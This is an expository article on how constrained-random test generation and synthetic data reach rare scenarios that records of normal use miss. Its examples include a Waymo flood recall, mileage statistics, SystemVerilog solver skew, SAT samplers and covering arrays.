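# Constrained random simulation and synthetic data for rare scenarios that observation misses

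## What observation misses and how artificial tests fill the gap

Constrained-random simulation and synthetic data are two ways of making artificial cases for a technical system. In constrained-random simulation, engineers write rules that a valid test must obey, and a program randomly generates tests that follow them. Synthetic data are examples generated by rules, a simulator or a generative model rather than recorded, and developers use them to train or test machine-learning models.

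Constrained random simulation and synthetic data both supply cases that are scarce in records of normal use. The *system under test* is whatever engineers are checking, such as a chip, a program, a vehicle's driving software or a model. Its *observational data* are the records of its normal use. Conditions appear in these records about as often as they occur, so most of the records concern ordinary conditions. A *rare scenario* is a combination of conditions that occurs too seldom in normal use for the records to show how the system handles it.

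A flooded road is one example. On 20 April 2026, an empty car belonging to the driverless taxi company Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Waymo recalled the driving software of 3,791 vehicles. By the end of June, its fleet had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, but very few of those miles can have been on flooded roads.

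### Why records of normal use are a biased sample

The most obvious cause of bias is rarity. Dangerous moments are a tiny fraction of driving under what engineers call the *natural distribution*, the frequencies with which conditions occur in real use. According to Liu and Feng's *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), ordinary cases in driving perception often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one. The usual techniques for rebalancing training data handle ratios below about a thousand to one. The shortage worsens as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to study.

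Avoidance also keeps rare events out of driving records. People turn around at a flooded underpass, and on the day of the incident Waymo restricted its service at times and places where flooding on faster roads was more likely. This was a sensible interim fix, but the fleet will now meet fewer floods, so its future records will hold less evidence about them than its past ones did.

Observation misses conditions that don't occur where a system operates, however long it runs there. Waymo notes on its safety data page that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own crash figures nor the human figures it compares them with include driving in snow.

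Records also depend on what people decided to count. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes on surface streets than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after three of them entered an active construction closure. Nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so a count of crashes would have missed those events even if it had covered freeways.

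### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5% and solve:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. The true rate may be far below this bound, but the record isn't enough to establish that.

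*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. It treats each mile as a trial and gives the required number of failure-free miles as *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*), where *C* is the confidence level and *R* is the probability of completing a mile without a failure. To match the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, *R* must be 1 − 0.0000000109. At 95% confidence, the formula gives about 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

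That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A single death raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles by the same binomial calculation. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure the death rate or to show an improvement on human drivers, and did the same for more common events. All the figures below are miles of driving at 95% confidence.

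| What the driving has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

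The benchmark has barely changed since then. NHTSA, in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for that year. But autonomous fleets now drive far more. In 2016 no known fleet had as many as a hundred cars, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release through test driving alone. By June 2026 Waymo had reached 271.3 million driverless miles. That is more than enough to compare injury rates, especially as a large difference takes fewer miles to establish than a small one. Waymo still considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and does not report them separately.

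Even when the average is well established, it is weak evidence about a rare scenario, because the relevant number of trials is the number of times the scenario came up. If, for illustration, a car meets a flooded lane once in ten million miles, then 271 million miles contain about 27 floods, and a faultless record in all 27 is compatible with a failure rate of about one in ten. If floods come once in 90 million miles, there are three encounters. The 3/*n* shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials, but by the exact formula, a faultless record is compatible with a failure rate of 63%.

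The calculation also assumes that every trial tests the same system under the same conditions. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the miles driven. The safety engineer Phil Koopman goes further in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, writing that every software update and every change in the surroundings potentially invalidates earlier experience (Koopman, 2025). Taken literally, this would reset the count of miles to zero every few weeks, which is surely too strict for a small repair, but nobody has a general rule for how much earlier miles should count after a change.

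### Building a flooded road

With artificial tests, engineers don't have to wait for a rare scenario to occur. They describe a road scene with a few values, such as the speed limit, the water depth, the length of the flooded stretch, the light and the traffic, and let a program choose the values.

A *constraint* is a rule that every generated test must satisfy. It may set an allowed range (water between 0 and 60 centimetres deep) or relate two values (no standing water on the crest of a hill). *Constrained-random generation* means drawing tests at random from those that satisfy all the constraints, so each draw yields a different flood. Engineers usually use a program called a constraint solver to do this.

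To track which conditions random tests have reached, engineers list in advance the conditions they want to see. Each listed condition is a *bin*, such as "water deeper than 30 centimetres" or "speed limit of 40 mph or more", and it counts as covered when a test produces it. A *cross* is a set of bins for combinations of conditions. For example, crossing four ranges of depth with three ranges of speed limit makes twelve bins, one of which is deep water on a fast road. *Functional coverage* is the share of all the listed bins that the tests have covered, so nine out of those twelve would be 75%.

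Coverage shows only that a situation arose. The *checker* tests whether the system behaved correctly in it, and the result depends on the rule engineers write. In the April incident, the Waymo car detected the water and slowed down, so a checker that looked for detection or a drop in speed would have passed the run. Only a checker with the rule "stop before water that the car cannot cross" would have failed it.

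Synthetic data for the same problem might be a few thousand computer-generated images of flooded streets, each labeled with the water's depth. The British government's guidance note *AI Insights*, updated in June 2025, defines synthetic data more narrowly, as data that people create to mimic the properties and patterns of real data. For rare scenarios, the useful step is to change the proportions so that sparse groups become common, which the note treats as optional. A perfect imitation would not help because it would contain as few floods as the original.

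Every method leaves a *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between what a system does in simulation and what it does in the world. For example, if simulated water is smoother or darker than real water, a car that stops for every simulated flood may still drive into a real one.

### Finding failures, estimating rates and training a model

People use artificial cases for three purposes, and a set that works for one can be useless or harmful for another.

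Engineers who want to find failures need tests that are possible and varied, and a reliable checker. Matching realistic frequencies only makes failures harder to find. Foretellix's *Verification, coverage and maximization*, a post from a company that makes testing tools for automated driving, gives the example of a small arithmetic circuit. The circuit takes two 32-bit numbers and a 2-bit code for the operation, and these 66 bits have far too many combinations to try. If a program picks both numbers uniformly at random for a million runs, the chance that either is ever zero is about one in two thousand, yet zero is where an engineer would expect trouble. Copying the numbers that occur in actual use is no better, and the post calls both methods "really bad ideas for finding bugs". It recommends deliberately favoring suspect cases, for example by giving 30% of the runs to each of two suspect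 corner cases and the remaining 40% to everything else. For driving software, that could mean including a flood in about a third of the tests.

A regulator cannot use such a set to estimate how often the car will drive into water. To estimate that rate, engineers need at least a rough idea of the natural distribution, including how often roads flood, how deeply, at what hours and in what traffic. They can still simulate floods more often than they occur if they weight the results to recover the true rate, a method called *importance sampling*. Estimation also requires a more accurate simulator. Engineers looking for bugs can replay a suspicious run and discard a false alarm, but when they estimate a rate, any error in the behaviour of the simulated traffic affects the result. Liu and Feng warn that such errors can make the car appear either safer or more dangerous than it is.

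Training has different requirements. The inputs must be close to what the car's sensors will deliver, each must come with the right answer, and they must vary enough that the model does not learn quirks of the generator. Liu and Feng give a mathematical reason why ordinary records are poor training data for rare events. A neural network learns by small adjustments, and the training program computes each one by averaging over a batch of examples. Suppose that the ordinary examples contribute only noise to this average. Discarding them then leaves the expected adjustment unchanged, and Liu and Feng prove that it cuts the variance by a factor of at least 10^*r* when one example in 10^*r* is critical. For events that make up one example in a million, the factor is at least a million. The proof also assumes that the typical size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether the example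 is critical, which Liu and Feng expect to hold approximately at the start of training. The result explains why a model learns little from a few recordings of floods among millions of dry roads, but it does not provide more recordings of floods.

A mix of scenarios that suits training may not suit other uses. A car trained mostly on floods might stop for puddles. The British guidance also warns that a model tested on synthetic data made in the same way as its training data may pass and then fail on real data, because the test and training data share the same mistakes.

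### The author of the generator must know what is missing

Someone has to decide to include floods in the generator. Every method in the field has this difficulty, and randomness removes only part of it. Random drawing can produce combinations that nobody thought of, such as deep water just past a bend at dusk with a lorry close behind, but only from the values that the engineers put in. If the description of the road has no entry for standing water, none of the tests will contain a flood, even if ten billion are run.

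Engineers can't detect such an omission from the coverage figure either, because it measures the tests against their own list. A list without floods can still reach 100%. In a post that describes coverage as "a reflection of our fears", Foretellix explains that testers work from hunches based on intuition, the specification and the design, and may forget to specify something.

A generative model that learns from records doesn't need a hand-written list of scenarios, but it learns from the same biased sample. *AI Insights* cautions that mistakes in sampling or measuring the source data carry over into the synthetic set, and that they can be subtle where attributes depend on each other in ways nobody has measured. For example, floods may coincide with power cuts that put out the traffic lights. If the records contain three floods, all by day and with the lights working, the model has no basis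 for generating a flood with the lights out.

In practice, engineers learn much of what they missed from failures. They find a bug, realise that their list lacked a whole group of conditions, and add new bins, which makes the coverage figure drop suddenly. Companies can also search their fleets for events they didn't anticipate. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's "shadow mode", which compares what a human driver does with what the software would have done and picks out the disagreements. This relies less on foresight, but the fleet still has to encounter an event before anyone can notice it.

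Knowing which condition is missing may not be enough to handle it. Waymo learned in May 2026 that its cars had trouble with freeway construction zones. It paused its freeway service, made corrections and began restoring the service in late July. In November, three of its cars drove into another closure.

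## How a constrained-random generator chooses its tests

Chip designers have worked out constrained-random generation most fully, because they need to find their mistakes in simulation, before a factory makes the chip. One round of the method goes as follows:

1. The engineer declares which inputs are random, such as a processor's operation code and the numbers it works on.
2. The engineer states the constraints, for example that the operation code must be one the processor supports.
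3. A constraint solver picks values for all the random variables so that every constraint holds.
4. The simulator runs the design on those values.
5. The checker compares the output with the correct result.
6. The simulator records which bins the run covered.
7. After a batch of runs, the engineer looks at the bins that are still empty, changes the constraints and starts again.

A computer can repeat steps 3 to 6 thousands of times without human help, using a new random seed each time. Engineers save the seeds so that they can reproduce a failure by rerunning the test from its seed. They do step 7 by hand or use programs that learn from earlier runs how to steer the generator.

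A small experiment suggests how many tests step 7 can save. In *Coverage-driven Stimuli Generation*, Yang, Wille and colleagues tested a simple processor and wanted 40 tests of each of seven scenarios, such as a reset, a subtraction and a jump. At first they required only that every test hit at least one of the seven. After 600 tests, the reset and the subtraction were still short of 40. When a program checked the counts after every 50 tests and dropped each scenario that had reached its target, 350 tests were enough. When an engineer also merged scenarios that can happen together, such as a jump and a push onto the stack, 250 were enough.

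In that experiment, the solver could target each scenario directly. Often it can't, because constraints normally apply to a chip's inputs, while the condition of interest is deep inside the chip. Foretellix gives the example of an internal buffer that has to be full while a nearby controller is in each of its five states. Engineers can fill the buffer by speeding up incoming traffic and holding back outgoing traffic, but doing so may also make some of the controller's states unlikely.

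### From e to SystemVerilog

Yoav Hollander developed e, the first widely used language for this method, in Israel in 1992 for his testing program Specman. His company, later named Verisity, began selling Specman in 1996, and the chip-software company Cadence eventually bought Verisity. The language combined random generation, constraints and functional coverage. Every field in an e program is random unless the engineer turns randomization off.

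The standards body Accellera then built the same ideas into SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog, a language engineers already used to describe their chips. Accellera's *SystemVerilog 3.1a* (2004) documents an early version, and IEEE (2023) publishes the current standard. Most teams build their test setup with the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), a standard library of reusable generators, checkers and other parts that is based partly on a similar method for the e language.

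### A million runs for an arithmetic unit

Hollander's Foretellix post describes a small arithmetic circuit that adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers. Its 66 input bits allow about 74 billion billion inputs, but the budget is one million runs.

One of those inputs, the most negative number (−2³¹) divided by −1, is a well-known source of trouble because the answer, 2³¹, is one more than a signed 32-bit number can hold. A million uniform draws have about one chance in 74 trillion of including that division. Numbers copied from real programs would probably do little better, since few programs divide the most negative number by anything.

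Hollander instead sorts the possible values of each number into eight groups: zero, the largest value, the smallest value, small negatives, big negatives, small positives, big positives, and any 32-bit number. Crossing the groups for the two numbers with the four operations gives 256 bins. If the generator chooses each bin equally often, each gets about 3,900 of the million runs. In one bin, the smallest value is divided by a small negative number, which the generator draws afresh each time. If "small" means −1 to −64, the troublesome division, by −1, comes up about 60 times.

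A tester who knows the design can add more bins. Suppose the circuit multiplies by looking up the answer in a table when both numbers are below 64, and by a slower method otherwise. Hollander would add bins for both methods and for the values 63, 64 and 65, in case the designer set the boundary off by one. Uniform draws would reach the table about once in 2⁵⁴ runs. Realistic draws would probably reach it constantly, because small numbers are common in real programs, but most of the runs would test multiplications that any working circuit gets right.

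### How a harmless rule hides a scenario

Constraints also change how likely each value is, and engineers may not notice. An example in Accellera's manual has two random variables, a single bit *s* and a 32-bit number *d*, and requires *d* to be 0 whenever *s* is true. The solver chooses the two values together, rather than choosing *s* first as the rule seems to suggest, and the standard requires it to make all legal pairs equally likely.

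When *s* is false, *d* can take any of its 2³² values, but when *s* is true, *d* can only be 0. There are therefore 2³² + 1 legal pairs, and *s* is true in only one of them. A team that ran a million tests a day would wait nearly twelve years, on average, to see that pair. The manual gives the chance as one in 2³³, which counts the illegal pairs too. *solve before and randc inconsistency* (Jones, 2010), a message to the language's standards committee, gives the correct count.

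The language's remedy is the instruction "solve *s* before *d*", which makes the solver pick *s* first, with equal odds, and then choose a *d* that fits. As Jones points out, the same pairs remain legal and only their probabilities change. But *d* is now 0 in half of all tests, which wastes runs if the engineer also wants variety in *d*. Rich, an engineer at Mentor, suggests in the tutorial *SystemVerilog Constraints* giving the two values of *s* explicit weights instead, such as 10 to 90.

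| How the solver chooses | Chance that *s* is true | Chance that *d* is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All legal pairs equally likely | 1 in 4,294,967,297 | 2 in 4,294,967,297 |
| "Solve *s* before *d*" | 1 in 2 | just over 1 in 2 |
| Weights of 10 (true) and 90 (false) | 1 in 10 | just over 1 in 10 |

The same thing can happen to floods. Suppose the description of a road scene has a switch for standing water and a slope with a thousand possible values, and an engineer adds a rule that water stands only on level road. If the generator makes all legal scenes equally likely, one scene in 1,001 has water. A second rule that allows water at only one of another setting's thousand values reduces this to one in 1,000,001. Floods are then about as rare in the generated scenes as in the records, even though the engineer included them in the generator.

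Ballance (2014), in *Getting More Value from your Stimulus Constraints*, calls such cases "random-resistant". He notes that the skew is easy to see and correct when somebody has listed a bin for the case. But teams run random tests partly to reach cases that nobody thought to list, and when the skew causes the tests to miss those cases, nobody notices.

Engineers can't get rid of skew altogether, because with most constraints no setting makes the values of every variable equally likely. Rich gives the example of two numbers from 0 to 3, *X* and *Y*, where *X* must be less than *Y*. *Y* is 3 in half of the six legal pairs but 1 in only one of them. Solving *X* first makes its three possible values equally likely, but it raises the chance that *Y* is 3 to 61% and lowers the chance that *Y* is 1 to 11%.

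The odds can also depend on the simulator. In *If there are two or more 'solve before' in the constraint*, forum user zz8318 reported drawing a thousand times from the same set of constraints on each of two simulators. A particular bit was true in about a quarter of the draws on one simulator and about three eighths on the other. The constraints contained two ordering instructions but did not specify which came first.

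### How solvers draw a test

The simplest generator picks a random value for every variable and discards the combination if it breaks a rule. This works well when most combinations are legal. *DEMOTIC* (2025), which presents a sampler for circuits, gives the example of a multiplier for two 4-bit numbers whose product must stay below 128. Of the 256 possible pairs, 224 obey the rule, so seven in eight draws succeed. But if only one combination in a billion is legal, the generator spends nearly all its time producing combinations it then discards.

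Commercial tools therefore translate the constraints into a Boolean formula, in which every bit of every variable is either true or false. The rule about *s* and *d* becomes 32 clauses, one for each bit of *d*, and each clause requires at least one of *s* and that bit to be false. Any assignment that satisfies all the clauses is a legal test, and tools differ in how they find one.

A *binary decision diagram* is a graph that represents all the legal tests at once, as paths through a series of forks. A program can choose a path at random, weighting each branch by the number of legal tests beyond it, so that every test is equally likely. But building the graph can be slow. Metrics' *User Guide* for the simulator DSim warns that the run time may be unacceptable for all but the most trivial problems.

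A *SAT solver* looks for one satisfying assignment without mapping the rest. It sets one bit, works out which other bits that choice forces, and carries on. If it hits a contradiction, it records the cause as a new clause and backs up. These solvers can handle millions of clauses. CMSGen turns such a solver into a random sampler by picking both the next bit and its value at random. Its samples look roughly uniform on many problems, but uniformity isn't guaranteed. The departure from uniformity happens to help with the rule about *s* and *d*. A program that followed this recipe literally would make *s* true about once in 33 draws, because *s* sometimes comes up before the program has set any bit of *d* to 1.

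DSim uses a SAT solver by default, and Metrics says the solutions are not necessarily equally likely, although the SystemVerilog standard specifies that they should be. Other tools use an *SMT solver*, which can reason about whole numbers and their arithmetic as well as single bits, and often uses a SAT solver for the remaining work.

*Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2014) presents UniGen, a program that guarantees nearly uniform draws from large formulas. UniGen first estimates how many legal tests there are. It then adds random parity rules, each requiring a randomly chosen set of bits to contain an even (or an odd) number of ones. Each rule cuts the set of legal tests roughly in half. For example, 26 rules would reduce the 4.3 billion legal pairs of *s* and *d* to about 64. UniGen lists the remaining tests and picks one at random.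 If too many or too few remain, it tries again with new rules.

If there are *N* legal tests, UniGen guarantees that the chance of drawing any one of them lies between 1/((1 + ε)*N*) and (1 + ε)/*N*. It requires ε to be above 1.71, so in the worst case one test may be about seven times as likely as another. Even this guarantee takes a lot of computation, because parity rules that involve many bits are hard for SAT solvers. UniGen keeps the rules short by using only bits whose values determine all the others, which allowed it to handle hundreds of thousands of variables. *CSB*, a tool from July 2026, still leaves the trade-off to the user, offering UniGen for almost-uniform draws and CMSGen for draws that only resemble uniform ones.

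Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman (2026), in *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation*, gave up the guarantee for speed. Their sampler runs thousands of searches in parallel on a graphics processor and discards any that reach a contradiction. On 41 circuits it was on average between 83 and 1,571 times faster than CMSGen, depending on the set of circuits and the task, and it passed the same statistical test of uniformity.

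Part of the experiment tested whether the samplers could produce rare outputs. For each circuit, the researchers simulated a large batch of random inputs, noted the output pattern that appeared least often, and used the samplers to look for inputs that produce it. The formula has to include the circuit itself so that the solver can work back from output to input. DEMOTIC, which searches by gradual adjustment and then rounds to whole bits, produced nothing for most of these rare targets. The new sampler succeeded, at roughly a hundred times the speed of another program of DEMOTIC's type. So an engineer who can specify a rare output can get many different tests for it, at least on circuits like these. However, every target had already appeared in a random batch, so the results are weaker evidence about patterns too rare to have appeared at all.

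### Uniform over what?

Chakraborty and colleagues defend uniform draws on the grounds that engineers don't know in advance where the errors are, so any legal test is as likely to expose one as any other. But Teplitsky, Metodi and Azaria, who work at Cadence, write in *Coverage Driven Distribution of Constrained Random Stimuli* that uniform draws are "rarely effective in real life scenarios".

One example generator produces data packets that a chip writes to memory. Each packet has a 32-bit start address and an end address that is no lower, and it counts as small if the two are less than 1,024 apart. The engineers testing the chip suspect bugs at the edges of memory, so they want packets of every size there. But in almost all legal pairs, the two addresses are far apart. If all pairs are equally likely, only about one packet in two million is small, and only about one in 190 trillion is small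 and starts within the first 48 addresses.

Teplitsky and colleagues have the stronger argument. Engineers rarely know as little as the argument for uniform sampling requires. Uniform sampling is also biased towards whichever group has the most members, which can depend on something as arbitrary as how many bits a designer used to store a number. It makes more sense for the runs that engineers set aside to look for problems they don't suspect.

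Engineers mostly use weights to change the odds. In SystemVerilog, weights of 1, 2 and 5 on the values 100, 200 and 300 produce them in that ratio, and if another constraint forbids 200, the other two keep their ratio of 1 to 5. A one-character mistake can change the result drastically. For example, an engineer might give a weight of 1 both to dry road and to the range of water depths from 1 to 60 centimetres. The operator ":=" gives every depth in the range the full weight, so one road in 61 is dry. The operator ":/" divides the weight among the depths, so half the roads are dry.

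Weights become hard to manage in large models. For the packets, Teplitsky and colleagues had to copy the whole list of bins into the constraints as weights and then add ordering instructions. Even rearranging the weights would have changed the results. Their solution is a generator that reads the list of bins and works out the weights itself. This saves labour but makes the generator depend more on which bins the engineers remembered to list.

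A *soft constraint* is a rule that the solver may drop if it conflicts with others. Engineers use them for defaults. For example, a general test setup might contain the soft rule that roads are dry, and a single test can override it by requiring a flood, without changing the shared code. DSim tries soft constraints one at a time, keeps each one that still leaves a solution and disables the rest. A soft rule is therefore a poor way to require a rare scenario, because if it conflicts with a firm rule, the solver drops it and generates an ordinary test.

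### Tests of no fixed size

Many tests have no fixed number of variables. A queue may hold any number of messages, and a road scene any number of cars. The generator can't apply the rules for a fifth car until it has decided that there are at least five. Accellera's manual therefore requires the solver to choose a list's size before its contents.

This order also affects the odds, mostly for the better. If a solver chose uniformly among all legal lists of up to ten random bytes, it would produce a ten-entry list 99.6% of the time, because there are so many more long lists than short ones. A solver that chooses the length first, with equal odds for each length, produces an empty list once in eleven draws on average.

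A value chosen early may leave no legal choice later. In *Efficient Solving for Dynamic Data Structure Constraint Satisfaction Problem*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk by mapping which variables depend on which. Their program splits the problem into blocks and solves them in order. It keeps variables that share a rule in the same block when possible. If a later block has no solution, the program goes back and tries again. It also attaches a switch to each rule, so it can turn rules on and off for the next test without translating everything into Boolean form again.

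Li and colleagues built this into VeriSim, a commercial simulator whose maker employs some of the team, and timed a thousand draws on each of 15 industrial problems. The new version was on average 24.8 times faster than the old one and 1.72 times faster than VCS, a leading rival from Synopsys. It was only about as fast as VCS on the five problems with the largest arrays or with entries that all had to differ, but on another problem it finished in 80 seconds while VCS ran out of time. Faster solving means more tests for the same money, but the team did not check how evenly the draws were spread over the legal tests. They also left soft constraints and user-chosen weights to future work, and engineers need those features to favour a rare scenario.

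### Rules that make a scenario impossible

*Over-constraint* occurs when a rule forbids a case that can really happen. Skewed odds only make a case unlikely, but an over-constrained generator will never produce the forbidden case, however many times it runs. For example, an engineer might write a plausible rule that a road can be flooded only while it is raining. That rule excludes flooding from a water main that bursts on a dry day or a river that overflows the morning after a storm.

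A rule that is too loose is easier to catch than one that is too tight, because it produces invalid tests, and sooner or later a strange failure makes someone look into it. Rich gives an example in which the average of two numbers must be below 8. In 4-bit arithmetic, 4 + 14 wraps round to 2, so the solver accepts the pair although its average is 9. A rule that is too tight produces no failure, and Ballance considers it the worse mistake.

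Some over-constraints come from the tool's default settings. DSim limits a random list to a million entries unless the user changes the setting. The limit is reasonable, since a list of two billion entries would take 16 gigabytes of memory, but a team that doesn't know about it may believe it has tested every length.

Functional coverage can expose an over-constraint if someone has listed a bin for the missing case and asks why it stays empty. However, coverage languages also let engineers mark combinations as impossible, which excludes them from the total. An engineer who believes that floods need rain will probably mark "flooded and dry weather" as impossible, and the report will then show full coverage.

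If someone thinks to ask about a scenario, a solver can determine whether the rules allow it. The engineer adds the scenario to the constraints, here "flooded and not raining", and requests a single test. If the solver finds one, the bin was empty because such tests were unlikely, and changing the weights can fix that. If it proves that no such test exists, one of the rules has to change.

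## How much random testing leaves uncovered

When the rules allow a scenario, the chance that random tests reach it depends on its probability and the number of tests. The probability that *n* independent tests hit a bin of probability *p* at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same calculation that underlies the rule of three. If the bin's probability is one in a million, a million tests have a 63% chance of hitting it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about three million tests, and raising it to 99.9% takes nearly seven million.

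### Filling every bin

Filling a whole list of bins takes longer than hitting any one of them. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after people who buy random packets until they own every card in a set. Suppose there are *N* equally likely bins. When *k* of them are still empty, the next test fills one with probability *k*/*N*, so the average wait is *N*/*k* tests. Adding up the waits gives

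*N*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*) ≈ *N*(ln *N* + 0.58).

Covering all 10,000 bins takes about 98,000 tests. The first half of the bins takes about 6,900 tests, and 99% coverage takes about 46,000. The last hundred bins take another 52,000, because by then nearly every test hits a bin that is already covered.

Ballance describes a customer's case in EEJournal's *Trading Cards and the Art of Verification*, an article promoting a tool that avoids repeating combinations. The customer wanted to test 100,000 combinations, at about half an hour per test. After eight weeks on several machines, random tests had covered slightly more than half. If the combinations were equally likely, reaching all of them at that pace would take more than two and a half years. Testing each combination only once would take under three months.

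Bins are rarely equally likely, and the number of tests needed to fill them all depends mostly on the rarest ones. Ballance gives the example of a chip that handles packets of 1 to 16,384 words. The engineers list 16 bins: one for each of the four shortest lengths, one for each of the four longest, and eight for the ranges in between. If the generator picks lengths uniformly, it fills the eight ranges in about 22 tests on average. Each of the other eight bins has a one in 16,384 chance of being hit in each test, so filling those eight takes about 44,500 tests on average, compared with 54 for 16 equally likely bins.

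Full coverage takes, on average, at least as many tests as hitting the rarest bin. If one bin in 10,000 has a one-in-a-billion chance of being hit per test, full coverage takes at least a billion tests on average, and coverage stays at 99.99% for nearly all of them. A single constraint can make a bin this rare, as it did for the bit that was true in one draw out of 4.3 billion.

### Covering arrays

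The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of settings. Thirty on/off settings have 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. A computer that ran a thousand tests a second would need about 12 days to try them all. Sixty settings have about a billion times as many combinations as thirty.

Yet eight tests are enough to try every *pair* of the thirty settings in all four ways: both off, both on, and each on without the other. Every setting is off in the first test. Each setting is then on in exactly four of the other seven tests, with a different group of four for each setting. This is possible because there are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven. Any two settings are both off in the first test, and both on in at least one other, because two groups of four can't fit into seven tests without overlapping. Since the two groups are different but equal in size, each contains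 a test that the other lacks, so each setting is on at least once while the other is off.

A *covering array* of strength *t* is a table of tests in which every combination of values of any *t* settings appears at least once. Using an array of strength two is called *pairwise testing*. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a system with 20 settings of ten values each. The system has 10²⁰ possible configurations but only about 48 million combinations of four settings' values. Each test contains 4,845 of these, so covering them all takes at least 10,000 tests. Kuhn and colleagues estimated that about 20,000 would be enough in practice.

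Random tests also cover small combinations quickly if the values are equally likely. The table shows how many random tests of the thirty on/off settings are enough for at least a 95% chance of covering every combination of a given size.

| Settings combined | Combinations to cover | Random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,740 | 37 |
| 4 | 438,480 | 248 |
| 6 | 38 million | 1,299 |
| All 30 | 1.07 billion | 25.5 billion |

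For the system with 20 ten-valued settings, the same calculation gives about 207,000 random tests to cover every combination of values for any four settings, roughly ten times as many as the covering array. If running that many tests is practical, a team may not need the array. But if each on/off setting is on in only 1% of tests, as a rare condition might be in real use, two particular settings are on together once in 10,000 tests, and six once in a trillion.

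Even testing every pair of values takes many tests when settings have many possible values. In *Tackling Random Blind Spots with Strategy-Driven Stimulus Generation*, Ballance describes network messages with six fields, two of which are lengths. Dividing each length into 256 ranges produces 70,174 pairs, which he thinks is probably too many to simulate. Wider ranges reduce the number of pairs, but leave more values in each range that the tests may never try.

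### Do most faults need only a few conditions?

Low-strength covering arrays omit nearly all the larger combinations, so their value depends on how many conditions must combine to trigger a fault. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page from the US standards agency NIST, reports that most software failures involve only one or two conditions and that all or nearly all involve no more than six. It calls testing every combination of four to six settings "effectively exhaustive", but notes that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

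Much of the evidence comes from Kuhn and colleagues, who analyzed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with fault records from earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings could have revealed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the recorded failures, and none required more than six.

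But records of faults are also observational data, and they overrepresent simple faults. Suppose a program has equal numbers of faults that need two conditions and faults that need six, and each condition holds independently in one use out of a hundred. On average, a two-condition fault then appears once in 10,000 uses and a six-condition fault once in a trillion. After a million uses, the records would almost certainly contain only two-condition faults.

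Consistent with this explanation, Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in the two groups of products already in use tended to need fewer conditions than failures in the NASA system, which was still in development. They concluded that failures in the field don't always come from rare combinations. Another possibility is that the faults needing rare combinations hadn't appeared yet. The systems differed too much in size and purpose to tell from this comparison. The medical figures are also incomplete, because 233 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices lacked enough detail to count the conditions, and those may well include the failures that are hardest to reproduce.

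Programs small enough to test exhaustively provide better evidence, because exhaustive tests find complex faults as reliably as simple ones. NIST reports that in multiple studies of such programs, tests covering four- to six-way combinations detected every fault that exhaustive testing found. Nobody knows whether this holds for large programs, because they can't be tested exhaustively.

The number of conditions can also be a poor guide to how hard a fault is to find. Kuhn and colleagues count the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket as a one-condition failure, because it required only a higher horizontal velocity than the earlier Ariane 4 had reached. A covering array built from Ariane 4 velocities would have missed it, however many conditions it combined. Results also vary by type of bug within one system. In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, testing all pairs found over 80% of two types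 of bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well where failures depend on the order of events.

Covering pairs and triples first is still sensible because it takes little effort and finds many faults. But we can't tell from the records what share of the remaining faults require larger combinations.

### Estimating what the tests have not shown

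Engineers can estimate how much behaviour their tests have missed without knowing what that behaviour is. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is based on the number of *singletons*, the outcomes that have occurred exactly once. If *n* tests have produced *f*₁ singletons, the chance that the next test produces a new outcome is about *f*₁/*n*.

If we set aside one of the *n* tests at random, its outcome will be missing from the others only if it occurred exactly once in all *n* tests. If *f*₁ outcomes occurred exactly once, the probability of this is *f*₁/*n*. So *f*₁/*n* estimates the chance that a test shows an outcome that *n* − 1 others did not. For large *n*, one extra test makes little difference, so *f*₁/*n* also estimates the chance that the next test shows a new outcome.

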